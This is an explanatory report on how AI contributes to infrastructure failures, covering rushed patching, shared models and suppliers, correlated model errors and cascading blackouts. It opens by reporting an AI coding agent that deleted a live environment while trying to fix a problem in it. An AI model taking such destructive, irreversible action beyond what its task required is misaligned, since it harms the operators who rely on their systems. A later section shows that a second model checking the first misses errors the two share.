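Amazon is right that the permissions were a cause, since Kiro could not have deleted anything without them, but this does not rule out the agent's judgement as another cause. An experienced engineer with the same permissions would probably have been less likely to delete a live environment to fix a problem in it. The agent's judgement affects how often it makes a bad decision, and its permissions determine how much damage that decision can do. Outsiders cannot settle how much each contributed, because Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

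A second dispute followed in March 2026, after failures on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal document. If Amazon's account is correct, the agent only gave advice, and tighter permissions for it would not have prevented the incident.

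All four cases happened at technology companies. They are good evidence that an agent can destroy live data, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes how many tasks agents complete in production without trouble.

### Flaws found faster than people can test the fixes

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and a patch is an update that fixes it. Before installing a patch, a careful operator tests it on a copy of the system to see what else it affects. AI has sped up the search for vulnerabilities far more than the testing of patches.

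Microsoft's monthly update fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). November 2025 was an unusually light month. The rise in October was smaller, about eightfold, from about 170 flaws in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

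Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Deploys 4,000 Workers to Patch Vulnerabilities* (2026). International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) reports that the related costs ran to hundreds of millions of dollars.

Operators rush to patch their software because attackers have AI too. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then look for operators who have not updated. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components on which everything else depends.

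For example, a bank might patch the software that encrypts its internal messages so that it no longer accepts an old encryption method that attackers can break. If a 20-year-old payments computer supports only that method, payments stop. The patch works as its author intended, and a test on a modern computer would not have revealed the problem.

### Which outages in November 2026 involved patches

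Between 10 and 17 November 2026, Apple, Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, all had outages. Many people suspected an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was neither a cyber attack nor a coordinated effort by another country (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain.

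Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also saw no sign of an attack. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026), he pointed instead to AI, which he said was revealing vulnerabilities in so many systems at once that organisations were straining them with simultaneous patches. He called this view preliminary. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) noted that his statement named no affected system and gave no technical findings.

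A spokesperson for his office later went further, linking the NSA outage and the "banking outages" to botched patches for flaws that AI had found, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*. The table lists the main claims about patching and how well the sources support them.

| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven patching lies behind recent bank glitches | Bank of America's chief executive, on the record | Fairly strong for his own bank, weaker for others |
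| Botched patches for AI-found flaws played a part at the NSA and banks | Senator Warner's spokesperson | Moderate: an identifiable office, but second-hand and without technical detail |
| Bank executives and the NSA told Congress the same in private | Three unnamed people, speaking to The Washington Sun | Fairly weak: anonymous and second-hand |
| Patching and upgrading old systems leads to outages like these | The director of national intelligence, on the record | Good as a general point, but he tied it to no particular patch |
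| The NSA's network degraded during routine maintenance | The NSA | Strong on what happened, but gives no reason for the maintenance |
| A software bug caused the Chase outage | JPMorgan Chase | Strong on the bug, but does not explain what triggered it |

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, made the first claim in remarks on 24 November (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). He is well placed to know what his engineers changed, but he also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since an outage caused by urgent security work sounds better than one caused by neglect.

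Many outlets repeated the Washington Sun's report, which makes it look better supported than it is. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quoted it at length, and *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cited it in a list of several different causes. Stanciuc noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. Tangermann's headline, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), presented the anonymous account as a public admission. All of these go back to the same three people. Warner's office may also have relied on the same private briefings, in which case it adds little independent support.

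The public statements from the NSA and JPMorgan neither confirm nor contradict the patching explanation. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include installing patches. JPMorgan's spokesman blamed a bug in a system on the bank's own premises. A patch could have introduced or exposed that bug, but so could many other changes.

The number of bank outages is also unclear. Forlini listed outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. But Bussewitz and Sweet (2026) reported in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* that JPMorgan said the problem on 16 November was only at Chase, and that it slowed other banks' transactions only when they involved Chase. Gatz (2026) reported in *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* that nobody had established whether the problems customers had at other banks were separate failures or effects of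 the one at Chase. Moynihan's explanation therefore may not apply to the Chase outage.

The other failures that month have weaker links to AI or none. Microsoft blamed an old server bug and denied that AI was involved. The FAA was investigating a newly installed router. Apple attributed its outage of 17 November to an internal update but gave no cause for one a week earlier, and United did not immediately identify the system that failed. No public information connects these four organizations' failures to patches for flaws found by AI.

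Clayton told Congress on 18 November that he had seen no sign that the outages were related. This does not rule out Warner's explanation. If five organisations each rush to install a different patch in the same week, the same pressure can make five technically unrelated failures more likely. It is reasonable to conclude that AI-driven patching contributed to some of the bank trouble, and plausible that it contributed at the NSA. In both cases AI's role would be indirect. It found the flaws, people chose how fast to install the fixes, and nobody has shown that AI wrote the patches that failed.

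### Poor implementation or a necessary phase

People who accept that patches caused outages disagree about whether better management could have prevented them. Amit Shah, founder of the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that this was "a failure of implementation". He said an AI model can find a flaw in seconds but has no information about what the fix will break, and the person who approves the fix sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. Jeff Collins, head of the technology company WanAware, similarly blamed testing and release procedures that still move at human speed. On this view, organisations should have strengthened those procedures before using AI to search for flaws.

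John Cosgrove, a consultant on security and resilience, told The Straits Times that the mistake came earlier, when banks used AI mainly to cut costs. He said this left them with technical problems they could not fix once the pace of change increased.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, considers the disruption a necessary phase. He agrees that staff do not always have time to test every update, but thinks attackers leave them little choice. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is inconvenient but better than a collapse. He expects the number of new flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their software.

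That forecast depends on the supply of flaws shrinking. According to Slashdot, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, doubts that it will soon, because each more capable model will find flaws that earlier ones missed. New code also adds flaws. If a bank fixes 500 flaws a month but its developers, helped by AI, add 600, the total keeps growing. Old systems slow the work further. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade computers whose designers never anticipated today's threats.

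The two sides mostly disagree about what would have happened if operators had waited. To settle this for a particular outage, investigators would need to know whether a normal test would have caught the fault and whether attackers were already using the flaw that the patch fixed. Rushing the patch was a mistake if a test would have caught the fault and no attack was imminent, but it may have been the right choice, despite the outage, if attackers were already breaking into similar systems. Operators have not published either fact for the November outages, so it is too early to say which explanation fits most of them. Some of the disruption was probably unavoidable, though not necessarily all of it.

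### The arithmetic of patching

Even careful patching causes outages if there are enough patches. If each patch has a probability *p* of causing an outage, and patches fail independently, the chance that *n* patches cause at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that a patch causes an outage, is 0.1%. An operator that installs 100 patches then has a 9.5% chance of at least one outage. With 1,000 patches at the same *p*, the chance is 63%. If haste triples *p* to 0.3%, the chance with 1,000 patches is 95%.

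These figures are illustrative, and several of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. Counting every fix as a separate patch may exaggerate the risk, because Microsoft combines many fixes into a single update and few organisations run every product it repairs. For a given bank, 1,200 fixed vulnerabilities may mean only a few dozen installations. On the other hand, patches can conflict with one another. Among 100 patches there are 4,950 pairs that could conflict, and among 1,000 there are 499,500. The formula also counts a frozen office printer and a frozen payment system equally.

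Delaying patches is also risky because attackers can move fast. The FBI warned on 13 November that some hackers using an AI tool had gained high-level access to systems in under three hours, as Gatz reported. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, only 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known by mid-November to have been used in attacks, according to figures that Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck gave The Straits Times. That share suggests that most patches could wait, but it may understate the risk because some attacks go undetected and quick patching may have prevented others.

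Suppose a bank has 1,000 patches to install, and a week of testing would cut each one's risk of causing an outage from 0.1% to 0.05%. During that week, each unpatched flaw has on average a 0.01% chance of letting an attacker in. An outage costs $2 million and a break-in $20 million. Suppose the 100 most exposed flaws, such as those in systems connected directly to the internet, account for 90% of the break-in risk. These numbers are hypothetical, and the table ignores any attacks before the week begins.

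| What the bank does | Expected outages | Expected break-ins | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs all 1,000 patches at once | 1.00 | 0 | $2.0 million |
| Tests all 1,000 for a week first | 0.50 | 0.10 | $3.0 million |
| Installs the 100 most urgent at once and tests the rest | 0.55 | 0.01 | $1.3 million |

Testing every patch before installing it halves the number of outages but does more harm overall than installing every patch immediately, because it allows more break-ins, and each break-in does as much harm as ten outages. If a break-in did less than five times as much harm as an outage, testing everything first would do less harm overall. Dealing with the urgent patches first does the least harm here, which supports Bressers's argument that defenders with limited staff need to know which flaws matter most.

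The saving depends on choosing the right 100. If the bank picked them at random, its expected cost would be $2.9 million, almost as much as if it tested everything first. A list of flaws that attackers have already used helps the bank choose, but comes too late for the first victims. AI could help rank the rest, although a model that overstated the danger of every flaw would push the bank back towards installing everything at once.

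A water or power utility may not be able to install a patch immediately, because restarting a controller can mean stopping the equipment it runs. The utility can instead disconnect the controller from outside networks until the next planned shutdown. This reduces the danger of waiting, but staff may then have to visit the site to do work they normally do remotely.

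## Shared models, clouds and suppliers

Two organisations that have never dealt with each other can fail at the same time if they depend on the same supplier. A water company in Ohio and an airline in Texas may buy software from different firms, and both firms may send their customers' questions to the same language model. If the model's provider has an outage, both products stop working. Until then, the water company may not have known that it depended on that provider.

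Products that use different models may still run in the same cloud region, a group of nearby data centres where a company such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out computing. A faulty network change in that region can stop all of these products. Models from different companies, running in different places, can also make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text.

An update to a shared model can do harm without interrupting service. Suppose 200 utilities use one model to read engineers' notes and book repairs, and the provider replaces it with a better model that writes the day before the month. The new model writes 4 March as 04/03, and the booking software at all 200 utilities reads it as 3 April. Each utility's tests, however thorough, missed this error because they were run with the old model.

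### The arithmetic of common causes

Engineers often install a second system to take over if the first fails. If each fails with probability 0.01 on a given day, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or about one day in 27 years.

The result changes if some failures have a shared cause, such as a cloud region that both systems use. In a common approximation,

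P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here *p* is the chance that each system fails on a given day, and β is the share of its failures that come from the shared cause. The first term covers days when the shared cause stops both systems, and the second covers days when both fail for separate reasons. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or one day in two and a half years, which is about eleven times the figure for independent systems.

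Almost all of that total comes from the shared cause, so the usual remedies achieve little. Adding a third system with the same weakness lowers the total only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the systems were fully independent, adding a third would lower the total from 0.0001 to 0.000001. With two systems, cutting β from 10% to 1% lowers the total from 0.00108 to 0.0002.

The same calculation applies when a second AI checks the first. Suppose one model writes switching orders for a grid and gets 1% of them wrong. A second model checks the orders and also misjudges 1% of them. It approves a wrong order whenever it misjudges that order.

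| Share of errors that the two models have in common | Wrong orders approved, per 10,000 written |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 100 |

Even at 50%, the check halves the number of wrong orders that get through, so it may well be worth having. But the utility could easily be misled into relying on the top row if it tests the checker with mistakes that its engineers invent. The checker might catch 99% of those and still miss 11% of the first model's own mistakes, because the invented mistakes do not include the errors that both models tend to make.

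### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of shared errors. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models in the smaller collection both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

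This 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong. It isn't a value for β, which depends on how often both are wrong at once. Agreement still matters when a checker solves a problem itself and compares answers, because the checker can catch a mistake only if its own answer is different. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

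Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A utility that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less protection than it expects. Company names are also an unreliable guide to which models share errors. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

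Different AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of the 0.77 probably comes from the events themselves, since when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The figures for people also come from other research, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

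Combining answers from several models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a popular wrong one. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors, though counting weak models equally with strong ones would also lower it.

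*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of more than 12,000 that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If each model had independently missed even 70% of the questions, there would probably have been no question that all of them missed. Some of the 160 may have had mistakes in the answer key. Developers have since replaced those models, and the tests cover exam-style questions instead of grid or airline work. None of these studies therefore gives a utility a number to put into the formula, but together they make it unreasonable to assume that β is close to zero.

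### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

Much of the theory concerns hiring. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can hire worse people overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. If two firms choose in turn from one ranking, its errors affect both choices. If the second firm ranks the candidates itself, it may notice a good one whom the first firm overlooked. Each firm still gains by switching to the more accurate algorithm, whatever the other does, so competition can leave both worse off than if neither had switched.

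The same trap could catch electricity utilities. Imagine ten neighbouring utilities that each forecast their own demand with a typical error of 400 MW. A vendor offers all of them a better model with a typical error of 300 MW. The typical error for the whole region is

σ√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where σ is each utility's typical error (its standard deviation), *n* is the number of utilities and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Neighbours share much of their weather, so the old models' errors might have a correlation of 0.2, which gives a regional error of about 2,100 MW. If the shared model errs in the same way everywhere, ρ is 1 and the regional error is 3,000 MW. Every utility's own forecast has improved by a quarter, yet the region needs about 40% more reserves to have the same protection.

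People can also lose out when separate organisations judge them with similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. That share was about 20% when each employer used a language model picked at random from 20, and would have been 75% if they had all used the same model. Similarly, if one agency's model wrongly flags a benefit claimant, another agency's model could do the same, even if the agencies bought from different vendors.

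Peng and Garg, two of the researchers behind that simulation, have argued elsewhere, however, on theoretical grounds, that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average. About as many people get jobs with or without it, and applicants the shared algorithm favours can choose among several offers. The argument depends on one applicant's loss being another's gain, so it does not apply to a power shortage, in which nobody gains the electricity that others lose.

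### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between visitors and a large number of websites, where it filters out attacks and speeds up delivery. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or from a bot, an automated program. A data file for that model stopped much of the network's traffic for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account:

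1. The bot detector relies on a list of features, the traits of a request that the model uses to make its prediction. A database query rebuilt this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to all its machines at once because bot operators change tactics quickly.
2. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to improve security and reliability. The change let the query see a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set it wanted, so it began to return duplicate rows.
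3. The model normally used about 60 features, and the traffic software reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200.
4. The newer version of the traffic software could not handle a file above the limit and crashed. From about 11:20, visitors saw error pages instead of websites.
5. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

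Engineers took a long time to find the cause. The permission change was reaching the database in stages, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it used. As a result, the network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to fail at the same time. At 14:24 engineers stopped the production of new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an old one and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06.

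The Cloudflare outage affected thousands of websites and services, including the social network X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025). It also disrupted a Cloudflare product that companies use to control staff logins, so many employees could not reach their companies' systems.

The learned model worked correctly. AI contributed only indirectly, because the model needed fresh data on every machine within minutes, and a bot detector with written rules could have needed the same. Cloudflare rolled out the database change in stages, but not the file that the database produced. Releasing the file in stages would have slowed its defence against new bots, but a ten-minute delay might have confined the crash to a few machines. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had sent a faulty file to its customers' computers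 in a similar way. Cloudflare said it would check its own files as strictly as files from users and add more switches for turning features off. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

### The AI outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages of a single service are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to fail at once.

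Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, from 14:43 to 15:17. Claude's errors ended at 16:16, and parts of Grok were out for about three and a half hours. More than 35,000 people in the United States and 2,800 in India reported problems with ChatGPT, according to Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026).

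The outages also affected the interfaces through which other companies' software uses Claude and Grok. A business that had built a customer-service line on one of these models would have lost it. The AI companies listed the products that failed but not the customers who depended on them, so it is unclear whether a utility, airline or public agency lost anything important.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, which makes Claude, mentioned only an infrastructure issue. But Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). One failure in Memphis could plausibly have affected both Claude and Grok. OpenAI's routing error looks separate.

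The three disruptions on the morning of 3 September overlapped for 34 minutes, far longer than a customer would expect from a rough calculation using the usual assumption that outages are independent. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a tracker that relies largely on user reports, counted about 22.5 hours of ChatGPT downtime in the previous 12 months. If three services were each down for that long at independent times, all three would be down together for about half a second a year. Outages probably cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers make changes, but even if all the downtime fell within 2,000 working hours, the expected overlap would be only about ten seconds.

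A company that kept Claude as its fallback for ChatGPT had no fallback while both were down. The effect on the company was the same whether a shared data centre caused both outages or they coincided by chance.

### Data centres and the grid depend on each other

AI also shares suppliers with the rest of the economy. Data centres need electricity, water for cooling and telecommunications links, and Pendleton and colleagues point out that the operators of these services increasingly rely on AI. A grid operator whose forecasting tool runs in a data centre on its own grid could lose the tool in a blackout, just when it has to plan how to restore power. Backup generators reduce this risk while they have fuel, but they create a different problem for the grid.

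On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end in case the fault had cleared. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each time, the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protection worked as designed.

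The nearby data centres had their own protection, which switches them to batteries or flywheels instantly when the voltage drops. Many data centres return to the grid once the voltage recovers, but some also count the drops. Typically, three drops within a minute move the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) report *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

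Too little demand is also dangerous for a grid. When generators have less power to deliver, they speed up, which raises the frequency, and the voltage rises too. In this incident the frequency reached only 60.047 cycles a second, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* put the number of data centres at about 60. Its headline is more alarming than NERC's review, which found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a worrying level.

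No AI failed, and the review does not report how much of the computing was for AI. But similar products from a few suppliers can produce the same kind of common-cause failure. Each owner had a sensible rule for protecting its computers, and dozens of sites with similar rules responded at the same time. The grid's operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for the sudden loss of so much demand.

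A similar event in February 2025 also involved about 1,500 MW. On 22 July 2026 a mechanical failure on another Virginia line caused a much larger one. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, saw its total demand fall by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes. The grid again withstood the loss, which was two and a half times as large as in 2024.

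AI training may also make data centres harder for a grid to serve, because thousands of chips compute and pause together and a site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. The OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* says such swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling units, but it is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence.

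### What regulators have done about data centres

When the 2024 event happened, NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres. In April 2026, NERC circulated a draft Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, telling grid companies how to study, monitor and connect these sites until it had permanent rules (NERC, 2026). Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that NERC later issued the alert.

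On 16 July, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to write mandatory standards. FERC (2026) set a deadline of 31 December for the first standards and for rules on which data-centre operators must register with NERC, and asked for a plan for further work by March 2027. The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover connection studies, operating data, communications and the coordination of protective equipment. They passed a final industry ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026), and NERC sent its proposals to the commission in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

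These first standards do not include the most direct remedy, a "ride-through" requirement that data centres stay connected when voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027, but on 16 November PJM asked the commission to approve its own ride-through rules from 16 January 2027. They would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such demand and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026).

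Data-centre owners have a reason to disconnect early, since a voltage drop can interrupt computers and cooling. PJM's engineers argue that the owners have set their equipment to be more sensitive than necessary. Grid operators had the same problem with wind and solar farms, for which PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019. The new rules would be mandatory, which seems justified because an early disconnection harms the grid rather than the owner who chose the setting.

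### The case for concentration

Sharing a supplier has advantages. A large cloud company can afford engineers on duty all night, spare data centres and security specialists, none of which a town's water department could pay for. When it repairs a fault, every customer benefits. The Colombian law results also support using the best model rather than polling many weaker ones.

Suppose 100 utilities each run their own forecasting system, and each system is down for 20 hours a year. Together they lose 2,000 utility-hours of forecasting a year. If they all move to one supplier that is down for five hours a year, the total falls to 500. Each utility, taken individually, is better off, and so is the average customer if the harm from one utility's failure does not depend on whether others fail at the same time.

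Whether failures happen at the same time hardly matters for some services. If 100 tax offices lose their chatbots on the same morning, callers wait or try again later, and the harm is roughly 100 times that of one office. Timing matters more for electricity because utilities help each other. If the grid can cover for ten utilities at once and 100 utilities use separate forecasting systems that fail independently, practically never will enough systems fail together to cause a shortage. A shared supplier would leave all 100 without a forecast at once for five hours a year, ten times as many as the grid can cover.

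Relying on one supplier therefore makes most sense where simultaneous failures do no more harm than the same failures would separately, and least sense where neighbouring utilities back each other up. Even there, a second supplier has drawbacks. Staff have to learn two systems, and the software that switches between them can fail. The utility also has to find out what the second supplier depends on. Contracts with both Anthropic and SpaceXAI might look like diversification, but Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX.

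## How one failure spreads, and what blackouts show

Unlike a common-cause failure, a cascading failure spreads from one component to the next. Three simple models describe how this happens. None reproduces a real grid, but they help explain two large blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

### When the survivors take on the work

Suppose ten servers each have a capacity of 100 and carry a load of 80. If two fail, the other eight carry 100 each, and customers notice nothing. If a third fails, the remaining seven have to carry about 114 each and overload. Every server that shuts down leaves more work for the rest, so the whole group soon fails and customers lose the service.

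The margin depends on how full the servers were at the start. At a load of 50 each, the group survives five failures, but at 90 it survives only one. An optimiser that moves the same work onto fewer machines saves money every day but reduces this margin.

Power lines can fail in the same way. In November 1965, five lines carried power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto. A protective relay, which disconnects a line when its measurements look dangerous, cut off one of them because the flow passed 375 MW, a limit the operators did not know about. Its load shifted to the other four, which disconnected one after another within 2.5 seconds. The disturbance blacked out much of the northeastern United States and affected 30 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

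Unlike the servers, power lines do not share a lost line's load equally. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* that the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. An operator who watches only the neighbouring lines may therefore miss it.

### When each failure causes more

A branching process leaves out the physics and counts failures. Each failure directly causes *r* more on average, each of those causes another *r*, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

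1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

If *r* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can continue until no components are left to fail. The last column of the table assumes that the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events.

| *r* | Average total failures | Cascades that stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
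| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

If each failure causes an average of 0.99 further failures instead of 0.9, the average cascade is ten times as large, but about four in ten cascades still stop after the first failure. An engineer who has seen only a few dozen incidents could hardly tell the two systems apart.

The branching process is closely related to the server example. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model in which surviving components with varying spare capacity take on extra load. In a very large network, the model's cascade sizes follow the same distribution as those of a branching process. As the network carries more load, each failure is more likely to overload something else, so *r* rises. An average *r* from ordinary days will therefore be too low for a heatwave.

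Operators can reduce *r*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, if they have time to act. Suppose *r* is 0.9 without intervention, and operators prevent half of those further failures. Then *r* falls to 0.45, and the average total number of failures falls from 10 to 1.8. If failures spread too quickly for anyone to act, the average total returns to 10, even with the same equipment.

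### When two networks need each other

Power stations need communications for their controls, and communications equipment needs electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled this mutual dependence as two networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some power stations disables their communications partners. This cuts other communications nodes off from their network, which disables more power stations, and so on until the damage stops spreading.

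If connections are random and each node has *k* of them on average, a single network keeps a connected main body as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial damage. For a coupled pair, more than about 2.46/*k* must survive. With an average of four connections per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the coupled pair collapses after losing 39%.

The coupled pair also collapses suddenly. Just before the threshold, about 31% of the nodes in each network still work, and with slightly more damage almost none do. A single network shrinks gradually instead. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also describes this difference. Hubs (nodes with many connections) make a single network more robust to random failures but the coupled pair more fragile, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

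Korkali and colleagues argued that this kind of model can mislead because the communications network in it has no useful function. They simulated a grid with 2,383 nodes, based on Poland's, in which a control centre read the flows every minute and reduced demand or generation to relieve overloaded lines. They varied how many nodes had a communications link and, for each setting, ran 1,000 trials that each disabled 5% of the nodes at random.

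In one version of the model, the communications equipment had reliable batteries, and in another it could lose power when the local grid did. In both, more communications links made the grid more likely to keep serving at least half its demand, and linking every node was best. Links did harm only in a third version, in which generators and customers at a node shut down as soon as its communications failed. Korkali and colleagues considered that version unrealistic because engineers normally design grids to avoid such shutdowns.

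The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what happens when a link fails. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found a middle case, in which a few connections between networks helped by absorbing excess load, but too many made the largest cascades larger.

The Polish result has an important limit when applied to AI, because the simulated control centre always chose the best action for the measurements it received. A learned controller that sometimes chose a bad action could spread harm over the same links. The result also supports designing power stations to keep running safely when they lose contact with the AI.

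### Why a quiet record proves little

Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large blackouts are rare but far more common than they would be if sizes followed a bell curve, as adult heights roughly do. Researchers have found this pattern in North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, a study of North American records, concludes that large blackouts account for much more of the total risk than small ones.

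Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, analysed between 6 and 17 years of outages at each of five US utilities. At one utility with 3,830 events, the costliest tenth each cost at least $2.40 per customer served, and the costliest of all cost $3,523, nearly 1,500 times as much. In the tail, the chance that an event costs more than *c* was roughly proportional to

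c^(−0.75)

Events at least ten times as costly were therefore only about 5.6 times as rare, so the largest events add more to the total cost than the smaller, more frequent ones.

This makes the average unreliable. For four of the five utilities, the fitted curve has no finite average. Real losses have a limit, but even when Ahmad and Dobson capped the cost at that of a month-long total blackout, those four would have needed at least 100 times as many events for a usable estimate. They recommend averaging the logarithms of the costs instead, which gives a stable figure for the typical order of magnitude. They also doubt that the records already include the worst blackout.

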